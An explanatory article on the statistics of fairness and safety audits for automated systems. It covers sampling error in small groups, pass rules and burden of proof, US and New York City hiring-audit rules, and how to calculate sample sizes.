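# Measuring fairness gaps and harm rates in small groups and rare cases

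## Why small samples let a bad model pass

A fairness audit checks whether an automated system treats groups of people differently, and a safety audit checks how often a system does harm. Both measure rates, such as the share of applicants a hiring model selects, the share of diabetics a screening model misses, or the share of a chatbot's answers that contain dangerous advice. Auditors calculate these rates from the cases they have, which are often few for the very groups and situations that worry them. For example, a random sample of 511 patients from the kidney-injury data in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a paper on clinical prediction models, would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. When a group has only 40 people in it, chance differences in who is sampled can make an unfair model pass the audit or a fair one fail.

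The true rate is the rate over the whole population of interest, while the measured rate covers only the cases the auditor examined. Auditors could calculate a fairness metric exactly if they knew the full distribution of people, attributes and outcomes, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, but they have only a finite sample from it. The population usually includes future cases. An employer who examines all of last year's applicants still has only a sample, because the model will also be used on next year's.

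### The metrics and a worked example

A group is any set of people or inputs for which the auditor computes a metric separately. Suppose a hiring screener, a model that decides which applicants go on to an interview, selects 1,000 of 2,000 people in a large reference group and 16 of 40 people in a small group in the audit data. The measured selection rates are 50% and 40%.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 10 percentage points. The impact ratio is the small group's selection rate divided by the reference group's, here 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Practice varies when there are more than two groups. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) calculate the gap as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest.

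Measuring error-rate gaps also requires the right answer for each person. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the screener selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. An auditor can compare either rate between groups or use Zhang and Chu's "equalized-odds gap", which is the larger of the two gaps.

Safety audits mostly use a harm rate, the share of responses or decisions of a given kind that are harmful. The arithmetic below applies unchanged to harm rates.

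### How much a measured rate varies

Write 1 for each person the model selects and 0 for each person it rejects, and let p be the true rate. For a person drawn at random this number averages p. Its square also averages p, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. The variance of one decision is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which gives p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent decisions add, so the total over n people has variance np(1 − p). The measured rate is that total divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n²:

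variance of a measured rate = p(1 − p)/n

This is the sampling variance, which describes how much the measured rate would vary between equally good random samples. Its square root is the standard error. The same formula holds for scores that are not yes-or-no, with the variance of a single score in place of p(1 − p). *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) derives this version for any group average of independent scores.

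Halving the standard error takes four times as many people because of the square root in the formula. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which is often untrue of real data. In the hospital records that Zhang and Chu used, 43 readmissions of Hispanic patients came from only 38 people. 43 such records usually provide somewhat less information than records from 43 separate patients.

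For the gap between two independent groups the variances add, even though the rates subtract, because an error in either rate moves the gap:

variance of the gap = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

At the screener's measured rates, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5/2,000 = 0.000125 for the reference group and 0.4 × 0.6/40 = 0.006 for the small one. The small group contributes 98% of the total variance. The standard error of the gap is 7.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. Adding millions of people to the reference group would reduce the standard error only to 7.7 points, while adding 40 people to the small group would reduce it to 5.6. A large total sample therefore doesn't ensure a precise estimate of the gap, and audit reports that state only the total omit the small group's size, which largely determines the standard error.

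### The chance of a wrong verdict

Suppose the auditor passes any model with an impact ratio of at least 0.80, a threshold that began as a rule of thumb for enforcing US employment law. The reference group's rate has a standard error of only 1.1 percentage points, so treating it as exactly 50% introduces little error. The screener then passes if it selects at least 16 of the 40 people in the small group. It selected 16. If it had selected 15, the ratio would have been 0.75 and the screener would have failed.

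The number selected follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when the true rate is known. The table shows the chance of a pass for four true rates in the small group, with 40 people and with 400.

| True rate in the small group | True impact ratio | Chance of passing, 40 people | Chance of passing, 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 12% | under 0.1% |
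| 35% | 0.70 | 31% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 56% | 52% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 92% | over 99.9% |

A model that truly selects 35% of the small group should fail, but with 40 people it passes about 31% of the time, because its true rate is only two thirds of a standard error below the 40% pass mark. With 400 people, the same 5-point gap is about two standard errors, and the chance of passing falls to about 2%. A small sample can also make a model with equal true rates fail, which happens by chance about 8% of the time with 40 people. In the 40% row, the model's true rate is exactly at the pass mark, so it passes about half the time however many people the auditor adds.

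A measured fairness gap looks the same whether it is mostly sampling noise or a real, lasting disparity. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, describe teams that retrain models in response to noise, which takes effort without making the models fairer, and other teams that dismiss real disparities.

In a safety audit the trouble takes a starker form, because harms are rare and the usual result is no failures at all. A model with harm rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails once in 1,000 cases, it shows no failure in 500 tests with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%. Were the largest acceptable harm rate one in 10,000, this model would be ten times too dangerous, and a 500-case test would more often than not turn up nothing wrong. Five hundred sounds like a large sample, but the expected number of failures in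 it is half of one. (How high a harm rate remains plausible after a run without failures is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

### Error rates rest on fewer people

Demographic parity compares selection rates, which count every member of a group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) notes that auditors can measure it without collecting the true labels. Error rates require those labels, and each is calculated from only part of the group. If 12 of the 40 people in the small group are qualified, the true positive rate is calculated from those 12 and the false positive rate from the other 28. For the true positive rate, the n in the variance formula is therefore 12, and a single applicant changes the rate by more than 8 percentage points.

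*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of a small sample. The researchers trained a model to predict diabetes with less dependence on age, and compared it with a plain logistic regression. Their main test set held 154 patients, of whom 13 were over 50, and 9 of those 13 had diabetes. The share of diabetics over 50 whom the model caught rose from 56% to 78%, a seemingly large improvement that came from catching 7 patients instead of 5.

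Some auditors require a minimum number of cases for this reason. Zhang and Chu calculated a group's error rates only if it had at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Asian patients in their hospital data had 141 records but only 13 readmissions, so the audit compared the group's selection rate with other groups' but not its error rates. The minimum keeps the noisiest estimates out of the results, but it also leaves unmeasured how often the model misses readmissions in that group.

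### Measured gaps where no true gap exists

With real data nobody knows the true rates, so it is hard to tell how much of a measured gap is noise. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) avoided this problem by simulating a classifier that was equally accurate for everyone. They generated true labels for a small target group and for everyone else, then made predictions by flipping each label with the same probability in both groups. Any gap between the groups therefore came from sampling. They ran each setting 100 times and recorded the 5th and 95th percentiles of the measured gap.

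One setting had 1,000 people, 30% of them positive, and an error rate of 10%. When the target group had 10 people, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188, so an analyst who ran the study once could have reported that the classifier favoured the group by 11.5 percentage points or disadvantaged it by 18.8. The range narrowed steadily as the group grew.

That range arises because the group has so few negatives. Ten people with 30% positives leave seven negatives, so the group's measured false positive rate can only be 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on, never the true rate of 10%. It is zero in about 48% of samples (0.9⁷), which puts the group some 10 points below everyone else. In about 15% of samples, two or more of the seven are false positives, which puts the group at least 18 points above everyone else.

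Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern in false negative rates and in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC gaps varied much more when fewer cases were positive. With an overall AUC of 0.6 and 10 people in the target group, the middle 90% of gaps ran from −0.232 to 0.286 when 40% of cases were positive, and from −0.561 to 0.404 when 10% were. At 10%, the target group has only one positive case, so its AUC depends entirely on where the model ranks that person.

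Zhang and Chu's results suggest that the same problem affects test sets far larger than the simulation's ten people. They used test sets of about 20,000 to 76,000 records and passed a model if its fairness gap was no more than 0.05. To see how far chance could move each gap, they redrew the test records at random 1,000 times. For 17 of 60 pass-fail verdicts, the resulting 95% range included 0.05, so another sample of the same size could plausibly have reversed the verdict. Many of the 17 came from the hospital data, where the groups were smallest.

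### Changes between training runs

Sampling variance comes from who happens to be in the test set, with the model held fixed. Results also vary because training the same kind of model twice produces two different models. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) isolated this second kind of variation by training a small neural network 50 times with the same split into training and test data. The fairness gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Nearly all of the variation in the gap came from the order of the training examples. When they fixed that order and changed only the starting weights, most of the variation disappeared.

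In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how such variation affects individuals. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of a dataset about reoffending, ran them all on the same test set, and measured how often two models agreed about each person. For nearly a quarter of people, agreement was about 50%, so the prediction depended on which model the developer happened to keep, and an audit of one model cannot reveal this.

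An employer who has bought a screener needs to know about that particular model, so only sampling variation matters. Someone who wants to know whether a training method produces fair models also has to allow for variation between training runs. The two kinds of variation can be similar in size. When Zhang and Chu retrained a neural network from a new random seed, 3% to 8% of its decisions changed, depending on the task, and its fairness gaps moved by up to 0.059. No gap moved by more than 1.1 times the width of its sampling range, and none of the network's pass-fail verdicts changed.

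Many published demonstrations of unstable fairness metrics do not separate sampling variance from the effect of changing the training data. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 50 samples at each of four sizes from a collection of biographies and trained a model on each to predict occupation. In the smaller samples, the gap between men and women in the true positive rate for surgeons sometimes changed sign. At the smallest size, the models predicted only 41 surgeons in the test data, so sampling variance must have been large. But the training data also changed with every sample, so the results cannot show how much of the instability came from each source. The five random splits used by Yata and colleagues have the same problem.

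### Three problems that share a name

The word "bias" refers to three separate problems in this field. Each needs its own remedy, so it helps to distinguish them. Choi and colleagues say that the word's different use in statistics makes algorithmic bias harder to define.

Disparity is a difference in how a model treats groups or performs on them, such as a true selection rate of 35% for one group and 50% for another. It is a property of the model and the population, so it exists whether or not anyone measures it.

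Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. A rate measured from a random sample is often wrong but unbiased, because its errors average out to zero. Reporting a gap without its sign introduces bias, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If the screener's true rates were both 50%, the measured rate for 40 people would still miss 50% by about 6 points on average. An auditor who reported only the size of the gap would therefore report an average disparity of about 6 points when there was none.

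Selection bias arises when the cases examined differ systematically from the population of interest. For example, the 40 people might be those who chose to state their ethnicity on the form, and they might have stronger applications than those who left it blank. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the sampling variance but not this bias, so 4,000 such records would give a precise estimate for applicants who state their ethnicity, but a biased one for the whole group.

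## Setting the pass rule and the burden of proof

Before looking at any results, an auditor has to set a tolerance, which is the largest disparity or harm rate the audit accepts, and a burden of proof, which determines the verdict when the data are too few to tell whether the model exceeds that tolerance. The model can either pass until the data show a violation or fail until the data rule one out. These two rules usually lead to the same verdict in a group of several thousand people, but often to different verdicts in a group of 40.

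If the tolerance for the hiring screener is an impact ratio of 0.80 and the reference group's rate is again exactly 50%, the small group's true rate must be at least 40%.

### Four rules applied to the screener

The threshold rule used so far passes the model if the measured impact ratio is at least 0.80, with no allowance for chance.

Under an equality test, the model fails only if the gap is statistically significant, which by convention means that a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than 5% of samples if the two true rates were equal. If the rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate is 1,016/2,040, or 49.8%, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.498 × 0.502 × (1/2,000 + 1/40)), or 8.0 percentage points. The measured gap of 10 points is 1.25 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

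A violation test presumes that the model is within tolerance, and fails it only if the number selected is so low that a model exactly at the tolerance would do as badly less than 5% of the time. A compliance test presumes that the model is outside tolerance, and passes it only if the number selected is so high that a model exactly at the tolerance would do as well less than 5% of the time.

The table applies each rule to a group of 40. A true rate of 35% violates the tolerance, and a true rate of 50% means equal treatment.

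| Rule | People selected for a pass | Verdict on 16 of 40 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 35% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 16 or more | Pass | 31% | 92% |
| Equality test | 14 to 26 | Pass | 56% | 96% |
| Violation test | 11 or more | Pass | 88% | 99.9% |
| Compliance test | 22 or more | Fail | under 1% | 32% |

With the same data from 16 people, the screener passes under three rules and fails under the compliance test. The auditor should therefore write down the rule and the tolerance before anyone sees the data, so that the employer can't choose a rule to get the result it wants.

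### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The easiest way to get a result of "no significant difference" is to examine few people, so that result alone does not show that a screener is fair. Suppose a screener selects 35% of the small group when equal treatment would mean selecting 50%. It passes the equality test about 91% of the time with 10 people in the group, 56% with 40 and less than 0.1% with 400. With three people it cannot fail, because even rejecting all three is not significant when a screener with equal rates would do the same one time in eight.

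Very large samples cause the reverse problem. With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, although hardly anyone would call it unacceptable. The equality test ignores the tolerance, so it can fail a nearly equal model when the sample is large and pass a very unequal one when the sample is small.

The violation test does use the tolerance, but it limits only the risk of failing a model that complies. With 40 people, the violating model in the table passes 88% of the time. The compliance test keeps the risk of passing a model that should fail at or below 5%, whatever the size of the group, so it is the only one of the four that supports the statement "this model complies".

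Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. They fix a margin in advance, presume that the new drug is worse by at least that margin, and accept it only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes the margin. A trial with few patients has a wide interval and usually fails, so the drug's maker has a reason to recruit more patients. Equivalence trials apply the test in both directions, to show that the difference is within the margin. If the selection rate for the group of 40 had to be within 10 points of the reference group's in either direction, the screener would have to select at least 22 people to rule out a rate of 40% and at most 18 to rule out a rate of 60%, so no result could pass.

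### Certifying a violation

The violation test is still the right one for a regulator who wants to fine a company. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, work it out in detail. They define the disparity ε as a group's average score minus a reference value, choose in advance the direction that counts as harmful, and test

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ against H₁: ε > ε₀,

where ε₀ is the tolerance. They call the strict use of this test violation certification. For early warning they propose a looser procedure, sensitivity screening, which accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

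Their certification test uses empirical likelihood, a method that doesn't assume the scores follow a normal curve or any other particular distribution. It gives each score a weight, with the weights summing to one, and multiplies the weights together. The product is largest when all the weights are equal, and the weighted average is then the measured disparity. To assess another value of ε, the method finds the weights with the largest product among those whose weighted average equals that value. The further the value is from the measured disparity, the more uneven the weights have to be and the smaller their product.

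The test divides the best product for any disparity within the tolerance by the best product for any disparity of zero or more. The test statistic is −2 times the logarithm of that ratio. If the measured disparity is within the tolerance, the two products are equal and the statistic is zero, as it is for the screener. A large value means no acceptable disparity fits the data well. In large samples, a model exactly at the tolerance gives a statistic above 2.71 about 5% of the time, and a model well inside the tolerance almost never does. The auditor can also turn the test into a lower confidence bound for the disparity. A bound above the tolerance certifies a violation. A bound between zero and the tolerance is good evidence of a disparity, but not of an unacceptable one.

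Tang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated audit of 1,000 observations in 26 groups, about 38 per group. In the version with normally distributed scores, the tolerance was a quarter of a standard deviation. A yes-or-no decision with a rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this is comparable to a tolerance of 12.5 percentage points. They repeated each setting 100 times and corrected for testing many groups at once, a correction that a later section explains.

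When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, as designed. When every group had a true disparity of 0.45, nearly twice the tolerance, the test found only 12% of the violations. In a group of 38, the test will therefore usually miss even a large violation, so failing to certify one is no evidence of fairness. The test became reliable only at much larger disparities. It found 91% of violations when the true disparity was 0.75, three times the tolerance.

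The more sensitive of the two screening tests flagged 46% of the groups with a disparity of 0.45. But it also flagged at least one group in 90% of the audits where every group was exactly at the tolerance, and in 30% of the audits where no group had any disparity. Some of these false alarms come from the test's design. It splits each group at random into two halves and flags the group if the halves differ, which happens by chance in 5% of cases whatever the disparity. It also flags a group if its overall disparity triggers a second check, which is set to go off 8% of the time at the tolerance. By the paper's large-sample formulas, the chance of flagging a group at the tolerance is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08, or 12.6%. An ordinary one-sided test set to the same 12.6% would find more violations, because none of its alarms would depend on how the group happened to split. An auditor who wants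 early warnings could instead run the certification test at a looser level.

An audit's result can depend as much on the tolerance as on the test. Tang and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using 2,174 Black and White defendants whom it had rated high-risk. A larger share of the Black defendants reoffended, and the lower bound for the difference was 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. The audit therefore certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points.

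### Which rules reward collecting more data

A company that knows the pass rule can also influence how much evidence the auditor has. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairness metric should not improve merely because someone collected less data. The paper focuses on intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once, because their number grows quickly as attributes are added. Three two-valued attributes, a three-valued one, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups.

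Two metrics, each based on a minimum level of performance that every group should receive, place the burden of proof differently. The "optimist's" metric starts from the presumption that the model is fair and gives the highest minimum that the data cannot rule out. For a group of n people with measured performance m, this is the upper end of an interval, m + 1.64√(m(1 − m)/n). The "pessimist's" metric starts from the presumption that the model is unfair and uses the lower end, m − 1.64√(m(1 − m)/n). For each metric, the overall result depends on the group with the lowest bound.

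Himmelreich and colleagues use accuracy as their example, but the formulas also work for selection rates. With 16 of 40 people selected, the optimist's metric is 53% and the pessimist's is 27%. If the employer examined 400 people and again measured a rate of 40%, the optimist's metric would fall to 44% and the pessimist's would rise to 36%. An employer therefore gains by stopping at 40 people under the optimist's rule but has a reason to continue under the pessimist's. The violation test and the compliance test place the burden in the same two ways, so they create the same incentives.

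The argument is even stronger against metrics that give each group a weight. Kearns and colleagues had proposed multiplying a group's disparity by its share of the population, since small groups are hard to measure. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group. The weighted disparity is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data, and 0.14 if it makes up 20%. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes in the first case, and no group under 1% could make a model fail, however badly the model served it. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that fairness rules should protect. They say it violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard must be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for others.

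They trained models on growing portions of widely used fairness datasets, and both metrics tended to rise as the data grew. But the extra data also went into training, so the models became more accurate, which alone would raise both metrics. The experiments show that an optimist's rule need not discourage a developer who is still training a model from collecting more data. They do not resolve the worry about a vendor with a finished model, for whom more test data can only reveal a problem or narrow the interval.

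The pessimist's formula has its own weakness in very small groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, m is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the model passes at 100% accuracy based on only two people. The compliance test in the table avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities.

### The cost of a strict burden

To pass the compliance test, the screener must select at least 22 of the 40 people in the small group, a rate of 55%. The small group must therefore be selected at a higher rate in the sample than the reference group to show that its true rate is not below 40%. A screener that treats both groups equally passes about 32% of the time. With 10 people, the screener must select at least 8, and one that treats both groups equally passes about 5% of the time. With three people, no screener can pass, because one exactly at the tolerance would select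 all three in 6.4% of samples, which is too often for the test to rule it out.

If the law required every group to pass this test, almost no employer could use any screening method, human or automated, because some groups will always have only a few applicants. Fair and unfair models would both fail, so a developer would gain nothing by improving the model. Presuming a violation makes sense where more data can be collected at a reasonable cost, or where passing an unfair model would do serious harm.

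The auditor can ease the problem somewhat by accepting a higher risk of error. If the auditor allows up to a 20% chance of clearing a model exactly at the tolerance, instead of 5%, the pass mark falls from 22 to 20 and an equal model passes 56% of the time. The auditor could also widen the tolerance for small groups only, but that would violate minimal justice. The data on the screener rule out true rates below about 27%, so a tolerance wide enough to clear the screener would accept an impact ratio of about 0.55.

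A better solution is to allow three verdicts. The auditor runs both the violation test and the compliance test, and reports a violation at 10 selections or fewer, compliance at 22 or more, and "undecided" from 11 to 21. The screener selected 16, so its verdict is "undecided." The auditor should also settle beforehand what follows from that verdict, which is a matter of policy, because without a set consequence people will soon treat "undecided" as a pass. The employer might have to collect more data by a set date, for example, or have a person review every rejection in that group until then.

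### How official rules treat small numbers

The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to enforce Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The screener's ratio is exactly 0.80, so neither provision covers it.

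Under the Guidelines, a difference smaller than the threshold may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In practice this combines the threshold rule with the equality test, and doubt about small numbers favours the employer. If the screener had selected 14 of the 40, its ratio would have been 0.70, but the gap would not have been significant and the employer could have invoked the small-numbers exception. With a group of 10, an employer could invoke it after selecting only two. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow an agency to look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

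The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to a July 2026 analysis by the employment law firm Ogletree. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Rescission would remove the official method for checking a selection procedure, but it would not change Title VII or end employers' liability. Ogletree points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over practices with a disparate impact, meaning practices that fall more heavily on one group whatever the employer intended.

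New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an employer who uses an automated hiring tool to obtain an independent audit every year and publish a summary that includes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no pass mark. The city's rules let the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then justify the omission and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

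An auditor in New York may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The screener's small group falls below that threshold, at 40 of 2,040 people (1.96%), but one more applicant in the group would bring it to 2.01%. A percentage is a poor cut-off because the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the data. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 19,000, even though its selection rate would be known to within a percentage point. In an audit of 100, the auditor would have to report an impact ratio for a group of two.

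Local Law 144 still applied in 2026, but employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this freedom has limited the law's effect.

### What pooling across jobs concealed

An audit can also overlook a group when it combines data that should be analyzed separately. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), a June article in the trade magazine *Human Resources Director*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools by Bommasani and colleagues. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them between 2018 and 2022, using models that score applicants on how they play a set of online games.

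With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This is well above the 0.80 threshold, and the ratios for all other racial groups also exceeded it. The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines require. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of their applications.

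Such disparities can cancel out when data are pooled. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 applicants to each of two jobs. The selection rates are 60% for the first group and 40% for the second at one job, and 50% and 70% at the other. Both groups have a pooled rate of 55%, although the second group's impact ratio at the first job is 0.67. Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave Dunham a similar example with warehouse and finance jobs. Local Law 144 does not prevent such pooling. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

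Separating the positions makes the samples much smaller, so the study's count is uncertain. Following EEOC guidance, the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they could assess adverse impact against Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect their results to understate the problem. The significance requirement also leads to an undercount, because a position with a dozen Black applicants will rarely meet it. However, some flagged positions may have true ratios slightly above 0.80, since a measured ratio below 0.80 and a significant difference together show only that the rates are unequal. These errors are unlikely to account for the main finding, because the share was still 10.6% after the correction for multiple tests, down from 17.6%.

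### Leaving small groups out

Like Zhang and Chu, Bommasani and colleagues set a minimum group size, requiring 30 applicants. Tang and colleagues dropped groups with fewer than eight people from one part of their COMPAS analysis, which removed six combinations of race and age. A minimum helps because a selection rate calculated from three people provides almost no evidence about the model, yet looks as exact in a table as a rate calculated from 3,000. Such a rate can lead to the pointless retraining that Fan and Wang describe, and publishing it may reveal what happened to an individual.

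The objection to omitting small groups is that they are often the ones most at risk. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups tend to be under-represented in data, so a group that is small in the audit may be large in the population. Excluding small groups also gives the employer an incentive to keep them small in the data, because making the ethnicity question optional and hard to find will leave more groups below the minimum and fewer ratios to explain.

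The main reason for a minimum group size is to avoid presenting an unreliable rate as reliable, but an auditor can avoid that without omitting the group. New York already requires publication of an omitted category's count and selection rate. A fuller entry for the screener's small group would give the 16 selections out of 40, the range of true rates consistent with the data, and the verdict "undecided". If even the counts would identify someone, the auditor can withhold them and still list the group as untested.

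## Working out how many cases to collect

With only 40 people in the small group, the audit of the hiring screener will usually end in "undecided", whether or not the screener is fair. An auditor can find this out before collecting any data by calculating the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a disparity of a given size. When the true rate in the small group is 35%, the equality test passes the screener in 56% of samples of 40, so its power is 44%, below the 80% that auditors usually aim for.

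### The formula for one group

Suppose again that the reference group's rate is exactly 50%, and let n be the number of people in the small group. If the screener treats the groups equally, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/n), and the equality test fails the screener when the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true rate is 35%, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/n), and 80% of samples give a rate no higher than 0.84 standard errors above 35%. The power reaches 80% when these two limits meet:

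0.50 − 0.35 = 1.96√(0.5 × 0.5/n) + 0.84√(0.35 × 0.65/n)

Solving for n gives about 85 people. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the general formula for a known rate p₀ and a true rate p₁:

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a true rate of 45% takes about 780 people. The gap is a third as large, and because the formula squares it, the auditor needs about nine times as many people. Counts of people are whole numbers, so the formula comes out slightly low. NIST recommends adding 1 divided by the gap, which raises the two figures to about 92 and 800. (The formula also assumes rates well away from zero, so very rare failures need a separate calculation.)

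The compliance and violation tests compare the small group's rate with the 40% pass mark instead of 50%, and they are one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96. A screener with equal rates needs about 150 people in the small group to have an 80% chance of passing the compliance test. If the small group's true rate is 35%, an 80% chance of detecting the violation requires about 580 people.

All these figures treat the reference rate as known. If the auditor had to sample both groups from scratch, detecting a difference between rates of 35% and 50% would take about 333 people, split almost evenly. Comparing error rates takes more people still, because each rate is calculated from only part of the group. If 30% of the small group is qualified, finding 85 qualified people means examining about 280. In the worked example in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, auditing an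 income model takes 855 people for a test of demographic parity and 1,379 for a test of true positive rates.

The gap used in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter, rather than one measured in a small pilot, which may be mostly noise. An auditor with a fixed sample can instead solve the formula for the gap, which gives the minimum detectable effect. For the screener's 40 people, this is about 21 percentage points.

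### Crossing attributes

A sample that looks large shrinks quickly when the auditor divides it into intersectional groups. Suppose 5,000 applicants are classified by five ethnic categories, two sexes, four age bands and two categories of disability. That makes 80 groups with an average of about 62 people, and most minority groups will be smaller than the average. If 6% of applicants belong to one ethnic group, that group has 300 people. If half of them are women, a fifth of the women are over 55 and a tenth of those older women are disabled, the sample includes 150 women from the ethnic group, 30 women over 55 and only 3 disabled women over 55.

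*KAISEN* (2026), a fairness benchmark for clinical risk models, has 78 groups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest group, Black patients without insurance, has 30. For a rate near 50%, the minimum detectable effect is about 8 percentage points in a group of 308 and about 25 in a group of 30.

### Dividing the sample between groups

An auditor who can choose whom to examine can sample groups out of proportion to their shares of the population. In stratified sampling, the auditor decides how many people to take from each group, then draws them at random within it. The table compares three ways to divide a sample of 1,200 people among groups that make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the population, when all rates are near 50%.

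| Design | People from each group | Standard error, smallest group | Standard error, whole population | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,080, 96 and 24 | 10.2 points | 1.4 points | 1,200 |
| Oversampling small groups | 900, 150 and 150 | 4.1 points | 1.5 points | 1,058 |
| Equal numbers | 400, 400 and 400 | 2.5 points | 2.3 points | 490 |

When the sample is not proportional, the auditor must reweight it to recover the population figure. This means multiplying each group's measured rate by its share of the population and adding the results. If the measured rates are 50%, 45% and 35%, the plain average of the equal-numbers sample is 43.3%, but the reweighted figure is 0.90 × 50% + 0.08 × 45% + 0.02 × 35%, or 49.3%. These weights correct for group sizes that the auditor chose. A later section covers the harder problem of correcting a sample that was already unrepresentative.

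Reweighting makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. The estimate's variance is the sum, over groups, of the squared population share times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's rate and n is its number of cases, so a large group with few cases adds a lot of variance. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted independent cases that would give the same precision. With equal numbers from each group, 1,200 cases have an effective sample size of 490. Moderate oversampling reduces the effective sample size by about an eighth and cuts the smallest group's standard error by more than half.

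The best way to divide a sample between groups depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. For a gap between two groups, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* recommends Neyman allocation, which sizes each group's sample in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric in that group. For selection rates between 30% and 70%, this is close to an even split. The tutorial's sample size of 855 assumes such a split between White and Black people. Black people made up 6.6% of its data, and the same formula gives about 3,400 for a proportional sample.

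### Paired tests

An auditor can get around the shortage of people by using a paired test, which answers a narrower question. The auditor takes an application, changes only the detail that signals the group, usually the name, and compares the model's two decisions. Any of the screener's 2,040 applications would work, so the size of the small group no longer limits the sample.

Pairing also reduces the variance of the estimated gap. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how closely the two decisions move together. The covariance is zero for unrelated applications but large for two copies of one application, because a strong candidate usually succeeds under either name. Only pairs with different decisions provide information about the gap. If b of n pairs favour one group and c favour the other, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard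 error is about √(b + c)/n.

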